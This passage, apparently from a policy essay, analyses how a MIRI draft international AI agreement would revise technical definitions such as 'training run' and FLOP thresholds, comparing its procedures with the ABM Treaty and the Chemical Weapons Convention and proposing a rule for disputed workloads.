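Negotiators can also agree on what a word means before they sign. According to records that FAS reproduces, the American delegation to the ABM talks asked whether a ban on "mobile" systems would rule out any launcher or radar that was not permanently fixed. The Soviet delegation replied in April 1972 that there was a general common understanding on the matter. An AI agreement could do this more thoroughly with an annex of worked examples, classifying cases such as a merged adapter, a quantized model and a trained cache. The annex should be public, unlike the 1978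 ABM definition, because companies would have to follow it.

### How the MIRI draft revises its definitions

The MIRI draft has a standing body and a quick way to change technical terms. Under Article III, the Coalition Technical Body proposes changes to definitions through its Director-General, and the United States and China can each veto them. In urgent cases the Director-General can change some rules at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Amendments to the main articles need only the consensus of the Executive Council, so the two governments could change the agreement for every member. Other countries can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years.

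This is much faster than the process under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues took several ideas from the convention and suggest that their draft could also borrow its distinction between amendments and technical changes. Under the draft, a government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days, compared with 10 under the convention. The draft's Executive Council can also order extra monitoring or make a country give up hardware, powers well beyond those of the old American-Soviet commission.

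The emergency power covers FLOP thresholds, the size of chip clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but not the definition of a training run. If a laboratory found a way to store trained numbers in a form that arguably falls outside "parameters", the Director-General could lower the FLOP thresholds the same day, but this would have no effect if the workload did not count as training. Restricting research on the method for 30 days might help, though not against a company that had already finished the research and was using the result.

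The draft's list of approved techniques has a similar limitation. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on this list, so a new method is prohibited until the Coalition Technical Body adds it. This default is sensible, and it avoids a gap in coverage like the 27 months it took to add a nerve agent to a schedule. But the list applies only to training runs, so a developer who denies that a workload is training can also deny that the list applies.

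The text is also unclear about what happens when nobody objects. In Article III the Coalition Technical Body "proposes" changes to definitions, which suggests that the old definition stays until the Executive Council approves a new one. In Article XIV it "may change" definitions subject to a veto, which suggests that a new definition applies unless someone objects. The second version would be better for software because routine updates could take effect without a vote.

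Neither version helps when the United States and China disagree. If an American company benefits from a loophole, the United States can veto the change that would close it, and each government will then follow its own interpretation of the agreement. The governments could have done the same with lasers under the ABM Treaty, but Congress restrained the United States. An AI agreement could not count on a legislature to do that.

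Removing the veto would probably make the agreement unacceptable to both governments. A more realistic fix is to decide in advance what happens during a dispute. The draft could add the definition of a training run to the emergency list and require any disputed workload above 10^22 FLOP to stop until the Executive Council agrees on how to classify it. Either government could then delay the other's new methods by refusing to agree. The rule should therefore exempt workloads that run only registered code on registered weights, so that people could keep using existing models during a dispute.
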